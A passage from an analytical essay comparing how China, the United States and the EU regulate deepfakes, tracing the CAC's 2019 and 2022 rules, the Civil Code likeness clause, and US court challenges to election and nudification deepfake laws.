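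The clauses on the nation's image can apply even when nobody is deceived. A cartoonish synthetic video that mocks a state ceremony fools no one, but an official could still say it harms the nation's image. Someone worried only about fraud or false beliefs would have had no reason to write such a clause. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) makes a similar point from a wider comparison. It sorted the risks named in government AI rules and found "Disrupting Social Order" only in China's.

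If the stability reading is right, Chinese officials were also protecting what people believe, but they put the state in charge of doing so. The contrast between a West that feared for public knowledge and a China that feared for people's faces and money would then be too simple. In support of this reading, TechNode reports that when the 2019 rules came out, a CAC representative listed national security, stability and public order, alongside people's rights, among the things that deepfakes put at risk. Because the statement dates from the CAC's first rules on the subject, it is better evidence of what officials had in mind than anything they wrote later.

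The rules on news show what guardianship means in practice. The deep synthesis rules ban synthetic fake news, and then require anyone who reprints news made with these services to take it lawfully from a recognised news source. According to Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022), the recommendation rules also forbid providers to generate fake news or spread information from unauthorised sources. A report can therefore be unacceptable because it is false or because its publisher is unauthorised.

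In Rini's argument, the public uses recordings to check powerful people. In the Chinese provisions, companies correct the public and report to the authorities. None of the 25 articles deals with the liar's dividend. (Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't deal with it either, so the omission alone proves little.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Chinese regime as limited from a liberal-democratic perspective because its duties serve the state's control of content and leave individuals little recourse. That may understate the role of the courts, which apply the Civil Code to the unauthorized use of faces and voices, but it is a fair description of the provisions themselves. They give a person whose face appears in a deepfake a complaints portal but no right to compensation.

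### How Chinese scholars describe the danger in 2026

Chinese scholars now write openly about the harm to public knowledge. In an article for Xinhua's Liaowang Institute, *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), Xin and Wang warn that if false information circulates for long enough, ordinary users may come to trust an AI-made "pseudo-environment" partly in place of the real world. They add that fact-checking often lags behind the spread of falsehood, which may undermine trust in the information environment as a whole. Much of their argument resembles Fallis's and Rini's.

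But Xin and Wang take their political examples of the epistemic threat from abroad, citing "representative democracies" and recent European elections. On China, they write about crime, including the country's first convictions of AI service providers over pornographic content and suspects who evade the police by changing servers. They call the infringement of individual rights the most direct risk. Their article, which comes from a state news agency's institute, therefore contains the epistemic, fraud and likeness frames.

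A working group at Renmin University's law school in Beijing uses the language of content control. In *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of AI content into personal, harmful and erroneous information, and discuss the difficulty of telling AI content from human work under the heading "information disorder". They want reliable identification because it helps in "maintaining the current order of online information content". They are concerned more with protecting this order, which the authorities and platforms keep, than with protecting a viewer's ability to judge a video.

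Yang and colleagues have a commercial reason, as well as a public order one, for identifying AI-generated material, because Chinese courts have refused it copyright when AI generates it entirely by itself. Both texts appeared years after the deep synthesis provisions, so they show how Chinese scholars think now, not what the drafters thought in 2021.

### What the old tools leave unexplained

The last two rows of the table count against the view that older internet controls explain China's rules. The 2018 rules do not mention labels or the consent of the person shown, and these are the parts of the 2022 text that deal specifically with synthetic media.

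The consent requirement follows a privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The provisions require companies that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to notify the person whose data they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. Although this can also be read as the CAC borrowing from existing law, privacy law is meant to protect individuals, so the borrowed rule already contained the concern that the framing view attributes to Chinese officials. Sheehan also traces official interest in deepfakes to a viral face-swapped video of an actress in 2019, which raised questions about likeness rights before the broader rules existed.

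The labelling rules support this view only in part. The provisions put the duty to mark all output in the same article as the duty to store logs, which suits a regulator that wants to trace a video to its source. But they also require a conspicuous label on content that might mislead, to alert the public. The police don't need that label to trace anyone, and it mainly helps viewers decide how far to believe what they see.

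The rival view also predicts too little change. The recommendation rules, which set up the registry, include a duty to protect workers whose schedules algorithms set, which had no clear connection to controlling content. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the clause was prompted by a September 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines. Sheehan argues that the CAC is unusually responsive to public anger because monitoring online discussion is part of its job. The public's view of a problem can therefore influence the rules through an agency built for censorship.

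Not all Chinese lawyers think the inherited rules fit, either. Yang and colleagues argue that generative AI companies need a new legal category because they are neither neutral hosts of other people's posts nor publishers of their own. They also think rules that mostly deal with bad content after it appears can't keep up with software that produces it in bulk.

The face-swapping app ZAO shows the limits of the older controls. When it appeared in 2019, the security assessment rules were already in force. They could have made the company verify its users, log their activity and keep unlawful material from spreading. But users were angry about the company's claim to their pictures, and none of those duties would have removed that claim.

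## The view that speech law and politics explain the Western side

Chinese regulators could extend existing internet controls, but American lawmakers had none comparable. The US Constitution also protects most political lies, and a federal statute shields websites from liability for what users post. On the view that speech law and politics explain the Western rules, these limits determined which rules survived, whatever lawmakers thought deepfakes threatened. Legislatures would end up with narrow laws against individual wrongdoers and few duties for platforms whether they worried about truth or about the use of people's faces without consent.

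American states provide a good test of this view. Several turned the epistemic worry into law by banning deceptive deepfakes before elections, and people then challenged those bans in court.

### Why lies about candidates are hard to ban

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, which protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man charged with falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor, ruling that falsity alone doesn't remove protection. Governments can still punish defamation and fraud, but only a person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result.

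In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its topic must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do so. A ban on loudspeakers outside hospitals would not face this test, but a ban on loudspeakers that broadcast lies about candidates would. Few laws pass, and courts protect political speech most strongly. Fake videos of candidates are therefore among the hardest deepfakes to ban, even though they most alarm people who worry about deepfakes' effect on public knowledge.

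Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to labeling rules as well, because such rules require people to add words to their own speech. The exception is commercial speech.

### What Section 230 does for platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts. If a user uploads a defamatory deepfake, the victim can sue the user but usually not the site. Federal law also overrides conflicting state law, so a state that wants platforms to remove deepfakes can't simply order them to. Texas tried something similar when it required platforms to monitor and filter what minors could see. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that Section 230 overrode the requirement.

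Section 230 is an obstacle for states but not for Congress, which can change its own statutes and required platforms to remove certain content in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Companies have also lost a procedural advantage. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states told Meta in August that it cannot appeal a ruling on Section 230 immunity until its lower-court case ends.

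### Texas and California

Texas passed its ban first. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be made with intent to deceive and appear to show a real person doing something that never happened. The SMU commentary *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* argues that the offence amounts to punishing a lie told for political benefit.

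Texas's highest criminal court has struck down a neighbouring subsection of the same election law. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* describes the case, in which prosecutors accused a Democratic activist of sending text messages presented as coming from Republican candidates. The ruling did not affect the deepfake offence, but FIRE, a free speech organisation, finds it difficult to imagine a court upholding a newer Texas bill that uses the same 30-day window.

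In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted one, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes. They give this account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

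One bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to take down deceptive election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* summarises the other, AB 2839, as a ban on knowingly distributing, with malice, election messages that contain materially deceptive content. The ban covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after.

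In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws, striking down AB 2655 under Section 230. Elon Musk's social media company, X, had joined the challenge. Its lawyers at Cahill (2026) argued that the law treated platforms as publishers of other people's posts and replaced the platforms' judgement about acceptable content with the state's.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's AB 2839 under the First Amendment. Judge Mendez found that the law singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker. It banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, but other people faced stricter rules. Mendez rejected California's comparison to defamation and fraud laws because the state had to show only that a video was "reasonably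 likely" to do harm, and because anybody who received the video could sue, injured or not.

Mendez accepted California's account of the danger from deepfakes and agreed that the state had a compelling interest in preventing it. Legislators had pointed to robocalls that appeared to come from President Biden and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The state's expert gave evidence that deepfakes can keep voters at home and damage their confidence in election results.

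The law still failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. Mendez suggested that the state could punish only lies that actually intimidate voters or false statements about when and where to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. He also suggested paying for public education or relying on fact-checking. California's expert replied that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to answer, but the challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and to its chatbot Grok. Chesney and Citron's point about corrections that arrive after the vote is a decent answer to this, but the state had the burden of proof.

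Satirists also had to add a disclaimer in type so large that it could fill the screen, a rule that Mendez wrote "would kill the joke".

California appealed, and outside groups were still filing briefs on AB 2655 in March 2026. A more modest California law still required candidates and political committees to disclose AI use in their own advertisements after Mendez first blocked AB 2839, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

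Judges elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park held unconstitutional a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media without a disclaimer, according to the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters, in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

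### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, mostly for procedural reasons. The 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024, legislators extended the period and added that a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

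Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with state legislator Mary Franson. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the February decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. The judges held that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. His videos carried a parody label, so a reasonable viewer would not take them for real, and the law didn't apply to them. Franson did have standing, because she had reshared the Harris video without a label. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to sue. The court refused to block the law and did not address whether it was constitutional.

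The same video thus helped Kohls win in California, where Mendez thought an ordinary person might believe it, and sank his claim in Minnesota.

The court has not reached the constitutional question in X's own suit against Minnesota either. In July 2025 the district court put X's First Amendment claim on hold because of Kohls's appeal but let the Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December Judge Provinzino rejected the Section 230 claim, also for lack of standing. X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, and its lawyer admitted as much (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that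 X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

X lost for a reason that also limits Minnesota's win. If a platform doesn't commit the offence when it is indifferent to its users' motives, the law probably applies to people who post election deepfakes but not to the companies that carry them.

These rulings support the speech-law view fairly well. The states framed the problem the same way, and judges in California accepted that it was a serious public concern, but constitutional doctrine still decided the result. No decision upheld an election-deepfake ban against a First Amendment challenge. Minnesota's ban survives because the challengers lacked standing or sued too late.

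### A ban on tools that undress people

A law meant to protect women and children from abuse, rather than to protect voters, has run into the same difficulty. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" by a combined vote of 197 to 1. Website operators and software developers may not let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that was absent from the original. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appear to depict children.

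Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. According to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, the company argued that the law might cover pictures of shirtless men and that a business whose users made 100,000 unlawful images would owe $50 billion. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) lists the First Amendment as the suit's only legal theory. The suit may omit Section 230 because that law gives immunity for what other people post, and Grok makes the images itself.

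On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank declined to block Minnesota's anti-nudification law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them open, MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

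Minnesota's legislators had changed the law's framing, victim and target, but xAI could still use the argument that had defeated the election laws. However, the Eighth Circuit did not explain its order, so the order is weak evidence of how the case will end. The law also had some effect before it was paused. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time of Frank's ruling.

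### Washington against the states

State laws also face federal opposition. In 2025 a House committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. By then states had introduced or enacted over 120 laws on deepfakes in two years, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are testing the limits of American governance*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department has since supported xAI against Minnesota, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported, citing Politico.

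The administration has presented its policy as a defence of free speech, but constitutional law did not require all of it. Biometric Update reports that the government ended more than $328 million in National Science Foundation grants, some of which supported deepfake detection. Detection research censors nobody, and no court would have struck it down. It is also one of the most obvious tools for anyone who sees synthetic media as an epistemic threat. Officials who described work against deepfakes as censorship still cut funding for it, so politics operated here through a frame that rivals the epistemic one.

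### Industry and perceived risk

Two related studies compare the American and Chinese records directly. In *Deepfake Governance in the US and China*, Li, Marabelli and colleagues (2025) used existing qualitative data to trace important events, legislative responses and industry standards in each country. They found that perceived risks and the balance of power between government and industry shaped the rules. They describe American governance as fragmented and reactive, and Chinese governance as centralised and proactive.

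Li's doctoral dissertation, *Tackling the Societal and Regulatory Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (2026), includes this comparison alongside two other studies. One reviews the literature on deepfakes. The other maps the competing proposals of American legislators, companies and the public, and uses them to model how such groups jointly produce governance. Li stresses that powerful companies tend to favour minimal oversight and that rules are easiest to shape while a technology is new.

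This work gives the framing view some support, because a perceived risk is close to what Entman calls the problem part of a frame. It can't settle how much perception mattered compared with industry power, since it used no interviews with the people involved (Li and colleagues plan some). Its contrast between reactive and proactive governance also needs qualifying, because Texas legislated in 2019, when there were few real political deepfakes to react to, and China's first deepfake rules came after the row over ZAO.

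Industry clearly had power in the American cases, but companies did better in court than in legislatures. Only one Minnesota legislator opposed a bill that obviously targeted xAI's product, and the company got the resulting law suspended within five months. Satirists and a satire website also won in court, defeating AB 2839.

### Did framing still set the agenda?

A defender of the framing view can reply that judges can only strike down laws that legislatures have passed. The First Amendment doesn't explain why so many states chose to regulate election fakes, or why California banned fakes that "undermine confidence" in a result. A legislature that wasn't worried about public knowledge would have been unlikely to write that clause. Lawmakers also went ahead despite the legal risk, which Chesney and Citron had pointed out in 2019. So framing may explain which laws American states attempted,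 and speech law may explain which of those laws they could keep.

That division seems fair for the United States, but accepting it weakens the defender's case. In the framing view, a frame keeps some tools out of the discussion, but California considered bans, labels, takedown duties and lawsuits all at once, and judges removed them later.

Speech law can push lawmakers towards the tools that the framing view associates with China. The remedies Mendez found acceptable include letting the person depicted sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. A state that turned to these remedies would be protecting people's reputations and likenesses, even if its legislators still cared only about the truth. So the growth of such laws in the West doesn't by itself show that the frame has changed.

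### The same worry in the EU

European lawmakers with similar worries faced weaker limits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression but permits restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, and European judges don't presume a rule is invalid because it singles out a kind of content. Platforms also have less protection, since under the Digital Services Act a service can lose its immunity if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up.

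As a result, the EU can keep rules that American states have lost. The AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, and it softens the duty for satire and art so that the notice doesn't spoil the work. The EU also has a counterpart to Minnesota's nudification law, a ban on certain AI systems that make intimate images, which applies from 2 December 2026. Xin and Wang note that the Grok images also drew criticism from Britain, France, India and the EU.

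But speech law doesn't explain why the EU only required labels for political deepfakes, since it had more constitutional freedom than Texas to ban them. Politics may explain it better. The member states run their own elections, and their 27 governments would probably accept a labelling rule more easily than a common criminal offence covering what people may say about candidates.

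## Which came first in China, the framing or the rules

If framing explains China's rules, Chinese officials should have been worrying about stolen faces and fraud before anyone drafted a rule. If the rules instead came from older internet controls, the regulatory tools should have stayed much the same whatever officials were worrying about. The political explanation concerns Western courts and legislatures, but something similar could happen in China, since companies and ministries both try to influence drafts.

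The fullest account of the order of events is Sheehan's 2024 study of the roots of China's AI regulations. Using a method Sheehan calls "reverse engineering", Sheehan breaks the finished regulations into terms and requirements and traces each one back through the ministries, the policy debate, Party ideology and world events. Sheehan dates a distinctive term by its first appearance in state newspapers and uses the number of later articles as a rough measure of the Party's interest. Conversations with some advisers to the drafters fill a few of the gaps.

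This method works well for tracing the origins of what ended up in the text, but much less well for finding tools that the drafters discussed and dropped. Without knowing about those, one can't tell whether a frame kept some tools out of the discussion. Newspapers also printed only what the Party allowed, and Sheehan acknowledges that most of the drafting happened in private. But several original documents are public, and they correct Sheehan's sequence at one important point.

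### The Yang Mi video

Chinese state media first covered deepfakes in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported on DARPA's project to identify fake videos. They became a popular subject six months later. Zhang (2019), in *'Face-changed' images cause stir online*, reported that on 25 February 2019 a user called Huanlian Ge, roughly "Face Change Bro", had posted clips from a 1994 television series on Bilibili with the actress Athena Chu's face replaced by that of another star, Yang Mi. Wan (2019), in *China Prohibits ‘Deepfake’ AI Face Swapping Techniques*, reported that the video had more than 100 million views on Weibo.

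Viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and whether the clips infringed Yang's rights in her image. Within two days Face Change Bro had taken the video down and apologised, telling others to respect copyright and likeness rights.

So far this is close to what the framing view predicts. The video contained no political lie, and the complaint was that somebody had used a woman's face without asking her. But Face Change Bro also defended the clips by saying they would help the public recognise fakes and protect celebrities from fake news, an argument that could have come from an American media literacy campaign.

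The press coverage also included American ideas. *Beijing Youth Daily*, writing about the scandal, cited a video explainer on deepfakes from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan found that almost every early state media article on deepfakes cited research from the United States. Some drew on technical work at New York University, and others on the fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made with the director Jordan Peele. Chinese officials who followed the subject in the newspapers would have read about the American worry over disinformation early on. If they chose different tools from American officials, it was probably not because they hadn't heard of the epistemic threat.

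### A clause in the Civil Code

The first legal response came from the national legislature, which was already drafting the Civil Code. Its Standing Committee had received a draft of the book on personality rights in August 2018, before the video. The second version went to the committee on 20 April 2019. Cao (2019) reported in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* that this version added a ban on using technology to distort another person's picture or mimic their voice.

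The timing suggests that the video prompted the clause, or at least hurried it along, but legislators gave more than one reason for it. Shen Chunyao, a senior member of the committee handling the draft, said that "some authorities" had pointed to damage to portrait rights, national security and the public interest. Wan reports that the official account of the revision also mentioned serious harm to society. Nobody named the authorities, though according to Sheehan, the legislators said "some ministries" had asked them to deal with problems such as face-swapping.

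The press, at least, was discussing fraud by then. Cao quoted a security specialist at the technology company Alibaba, whose team had found hackers using stolen driving-licence data and 3D synthesis software to commit fraud in 2017.

So legislators who had heard warnings about national security responded by giving individuals a right against forgers, most likely because they were writing a civil code, and civil codes consist largely of private rights. The Code's book on personality rights also had wider origins than deepfakes. *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code* (Wang and Xiong, 2020) attributes it to growing awareness of personal rights and to a range of new technologies, including the mass collection of facial data, apps that publish debtors' details to shame them into paying, and gene editing. Wang and Xiong count 89,482 published Chinese judgments containing the word "privacy",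 of which courts decided only 26 before 2009. Wang is not a neutral source, since Cao's article quotes Wang in favour of legislating on face-swapping. The public sent in close to 900,000 comments on the Code, according to NPC Observer's *A Guide to China's Civil Code* (2020).

That partly supports the framing view. Concern for a person's face and name was real and widespread in China before the scandal. But it was part of the Code as a whole, and the deepfake clause could be based on it without any new framing.

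The full legislature adopted the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020). Sheehan writes that the legislature formally adopted the amendments in June 2019, but official documents contradict this. In a December 2019 report on the draft Code, Shen told the Standing Committee that the book on personality rights had had its third reading that August.

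The likeness clause was still a draft when the face-swapping app Zao appeared in August 2019. Content regulators then issued China's first binding rules on deepfakes, which came into force a year before the clause did.

### Zao and the rules of November 2019

Zao reached the top of the free entertainment list in Apple's Chinese app store within two days, according to the South China Morning Post. In the following weeks, commentators criticised the app over privacy and the risk of misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director how the agency would regulate it. At the end of November, the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly published rules on online audio and video services. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to the controversy. An article the CAC reposted on its website praised the agency for meeting "the urgent demands of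 the broad masses of people".

What the masses had demanded was mostly control over their own photographs. The November 2019 rules set no limit on the rights that an app can claim over its users' pictures. The duties fall on different matters:

- Services must verify users' identities, and anyone who refuses can't post (Article 8).
- A company must carry out a security assessment before launching a service that uses deep learning or virtual reality and has "media properties or social mobilisation functions" (Article 10).
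- Companies and users must conspicuously label "non-genuine" audio and video made with such technology, and must not use it to make or spread fake news (Article 11).
- Platforms must install software that detects unlawful and non-genuine material, and must stop transmitting unlabelled fakes until somebody labels them (Article 12).
- Platforms must rebut rumours spread by synthetic media and report them to the authorities (Article 13).

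The rules mention likeness only in Article 9, in a list of prohibited content that begins with incitement to subvert the state. The opening article gives their legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law and four existing sets of rules on internet services, online news, online culture and audiovisual programmes. It cites no law on privacy or personal rights.

The CAC explained its reasons in published answers to journalists' questions. It said China had 759 million online video users and that deepfakes could concentrate and magnify the risks that came with them. It named a risk to political security, in addition to the risks to national security and public order that TechNode reported. Harm to people's lawful rights usually came last in its lists, and fraud didn't appear. Xinhua's *China issues regulation for online audio, video services* (2019) gave English readers a milder version, citing illegal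 and malicious information and infringement of people's rights. Comparisons that rely on English-language reports may therefore make the Chinese regulator look more concerned with individuals than it was.

This is the best evidence in the sequence for the view that older internet controls explain China's rules. When people complained about their photographs, the agency responded with the tools it already used for other problems.

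Two of the 2019 tools also fit the framing view poorly. On that view, detection software should appeal to governments that fear for public knowledge, yet China required platforms to use it before the EU had proposed its AI Act. The labelling duty depended on whether the material was genuine, which is closer to the EU's later definition of a deepfake than to a test of consent. The CAC evidently cared whether people believed falsehoods. It wanted platforms to find them, and it reserved news for state-approved publishers.

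### The committee and the Party's instruction

The CAC had begun studying deepfakes before it issued those rules. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies, universities and state bodies, to create a Cyberspace Technical Committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the use of AI to spot illegal content.

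Sheehan reconstructed this work from a slide deck the alliance posted on its website in 2020. For recommendation algorithms, the committee drafted an industry pledge and technical requirements. For deepfakes, it mainly collected information and worked on detection. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes. It also drafted methods for testing detectors and built a "prototype system for fabricated video management". Little else is known about that system.

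The CAC had thus grouped deepfakes with news feeds and illegal content from the beginning. It is unclear whether it did so before or after 25 February 2019, because Sheehan gives the date only as "early 2019". If the committee came first, the CAC was already working on deepfakes when the public started arguing about the Yang Mi video.

The Covid-19 pandemic slowed regulation in the first half of 2020. In December the Party's Central Committee issued a plan for building a "rule of law society" between 2020 and 2025. In DigiChina's English text, *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020), item 22 calls for rules on livestreaming, self-published media, question-and-answer sites and "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes and other such new technology applications". The item is in a chapter on governing cyberspace, but the plan doesn't explain what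 was wrong with deepfakes. Sheehan reads the inclusion of algorithmic recommendations and deepfakes as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the agency for both technologies and had now got them onto the Party's agenda. If so, the Party's instruction came partly from the regulator itself.

### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

Tencent's in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, called 2020 the first year of deep synthesis as a business in the title of a May 2020 report on AI-generated content. Tencent had good reason to care about synthetic media. Besides WeChat, it owned streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, which could all use the technology, and the CAC had shown that it meant to regulate deepfakes.

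The report called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all AI-generated content, because the word stigmatised a technology with uses in entertainment, education and health care. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement. The report discussed fraud, misinformation and election interference, along with American and European proposals for dealing with them, but concluded that the technology "won't erode truth in society" and poses no danger to the world order. It argued that governments should be tolerant and avoid rushing into regulation.

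They were arguing against Western alarm about truth, and they presumably expected some Chinese readers to share it. Tencent had a commercial motive for reassuring those readers, but the complaint about the word was fair, since a translated voice-over or a computer-generated landscape is not a fake in any useful sense.

Tencent continued the effort in July 2020, when its institute published an article saying that the Civil Code now covered "AI deep synthesis", although the clause is about forgery using information technology. The white paper that MIT Technology Review covered, which called for prudence, took the same approach.

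According to Sheehan, "deep synthesis" had never appeared in state media before the May report. Its use grew somewhat over the next eighteen months, but the Central Committee's December 2020 plan still used "deepfake". The draft that the CAC published in January 2022 used "deep synthesis" in its title and throughout its text. "Deepfake" appeared only in the accompanying explanation, where the CAC cited the Party's instruction. Official documents must therefore have changed terms in the thirteen months between the plan and the draft.

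Sheehan calls it a mystery how the term "deep synthesis" entered China's rules. He suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for it, or that it had become common among policy experts by the time the drafters needed a term.

The wider term came with a wider definition. In 2019 the CAC had required labels on audio and video made with "deep learning, virtual reality" and similar technology if the result was non-genuine. The 2022 draft kept those examples but added text and dropped the condition that the result be non-genuine, so even a truthful chatbot summary counted. Sheehan thinks the report may have partly backfired on Tencent, because it showed a whole range of uses to regulators who had mostly been thinking about face-swapping. The CAC may also have already intended to regulate broadly, since the 2019 phrase "new technologies and new applications" was itself broad.

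This episode is the clearest case in China of a new description changing a rule, and the description came from a company, Tencent. It changed what the rule covered but did not bring the tolerance Tencent wanted, and the draft still included the identity checks, content reviews and labels of 2019. Sheehan describes 2020 to 2022 as a period when the CAC relied less on companies to regulate themselves and was sometimes uncompromising with them, so Tencent's plea for restraint came at a bad time.

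### From the draft to the final rules

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) contains the draft in English and Chinese. In a note in the Chinese text, the CAC gives three reasons for acting. The first is that the Party had told it to. The second is that lawbreakers were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, defame people and commit fraud by impersonation, which hurt the public and could even endanger national security and stability. The third is that the CAC's earlier rules, including those of 2019, needed more detail.

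Each explanation fits some of the CAC's reasons. The harms to individuals match the concerns that the framing view attributes to Chinese officials, and they include fraud, which the CAC had not named in 2019. The other two reasons are about obeying the Party and extending existing rules. The CAC didn't cite public knowledge as a reason, although the draft required platforms to rebut false information.

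According to the note, officials also visited companies, universities and research institutes, looked at foreign regulation, and held seminars with technical and legal experts during the drafting. Sheehan adds that the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have written the text, because that office collected the public comments. Such a draft normally circulates among the CAC's other bureaus and then the ministries before publication, and among the ministries again afterwards. The CAC published the draft alone. According to the order issuing the final rules, the CAC approved them on 3 November 2022, and the heads of the industry and police ministries signed with it on 25 November.

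The draft banned "false information" and content that infringed rights of reputation, image, privacy and intellectual property. Ten months later, the final Article 6 replaced the list of rights with a general phrase about other people's lawful rights and interests, and replaced "false information" with a specific ban on fake news. Harming the nation's image became an offence, and the nation's image was added to the subjects that trigger a security assessment. Removing the list of rights probably made little legal difference, since the final rules still ban whatever other laws ban, but the additions lean towards protecting the state.

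A year earlier, the CAC had also added a fake-news ban to its rules on recommendation algorithms between the draft and the final version, as Graham Webster points out in a note to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The ban paralleled Article 11 of the 2019 audiovisual rules. A clause from a hurried regulation about video apps had thus moved into rules on news feeds and then into rules on deep synthesis.

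The labelling rule changed in a different direction. The draft required a prominent label on synthetic speech, faces, virtual scenes and several other kinds of content, whether or not anyone was likely to mistake them for real. The final rules require one where content might confuse or mislead the public. This wording, which appeared only at the very end, fits a concern about what viewers believe. Companies would also want it, because it exempts a great deal of harmless material. They gained on registration too, since the draft required every provider to file and the final rules require it only of services that can sway opinion or mobilise people.

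The consent requirement, by contrast, was already in the January draft. Whatever put it there, it was not the public consultation.

### Which explanation the sequence favours

Beside each other, the reasons that Chinese officials gave look more alike than the rules they wrote.

| Date | Text | Harms that officials named | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Draft Civil Code, second reading | Portrait rights, national security, public interest | A personal right against forged pictures and voices |
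| November 2019 | Audiovisual rules | Political and national security, public safety, unlawful content, people's rights | Identity checks, labels, detection, fake-news ban |
| January 2022 | Deep synthesis draft | Unlawful content, defamation, fraud, security and stability | The 2019 tools, plus consent and filing |

The first two rows show two Chinese institutions responding to face-swapping within seven months. Both named harm to individuals and harm to national security, but the legislature created a private right and the content regulator imposed duties on platforms. The difference seems to come from the kind of rule each institution usually made.

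Shen put portrait rights first among the harms, while the CAC usually put security first. A defender of the framing view could reasonably argue that each may have had its own dominant picture of the problem. But if one government held two framings, a single "Chinese framing" could not explain the difference from the West. Fraud, which figures prominently in that supposed framing, appears in the CAC's stated reasons only in 2022, after the agency had chosen most of its tools.

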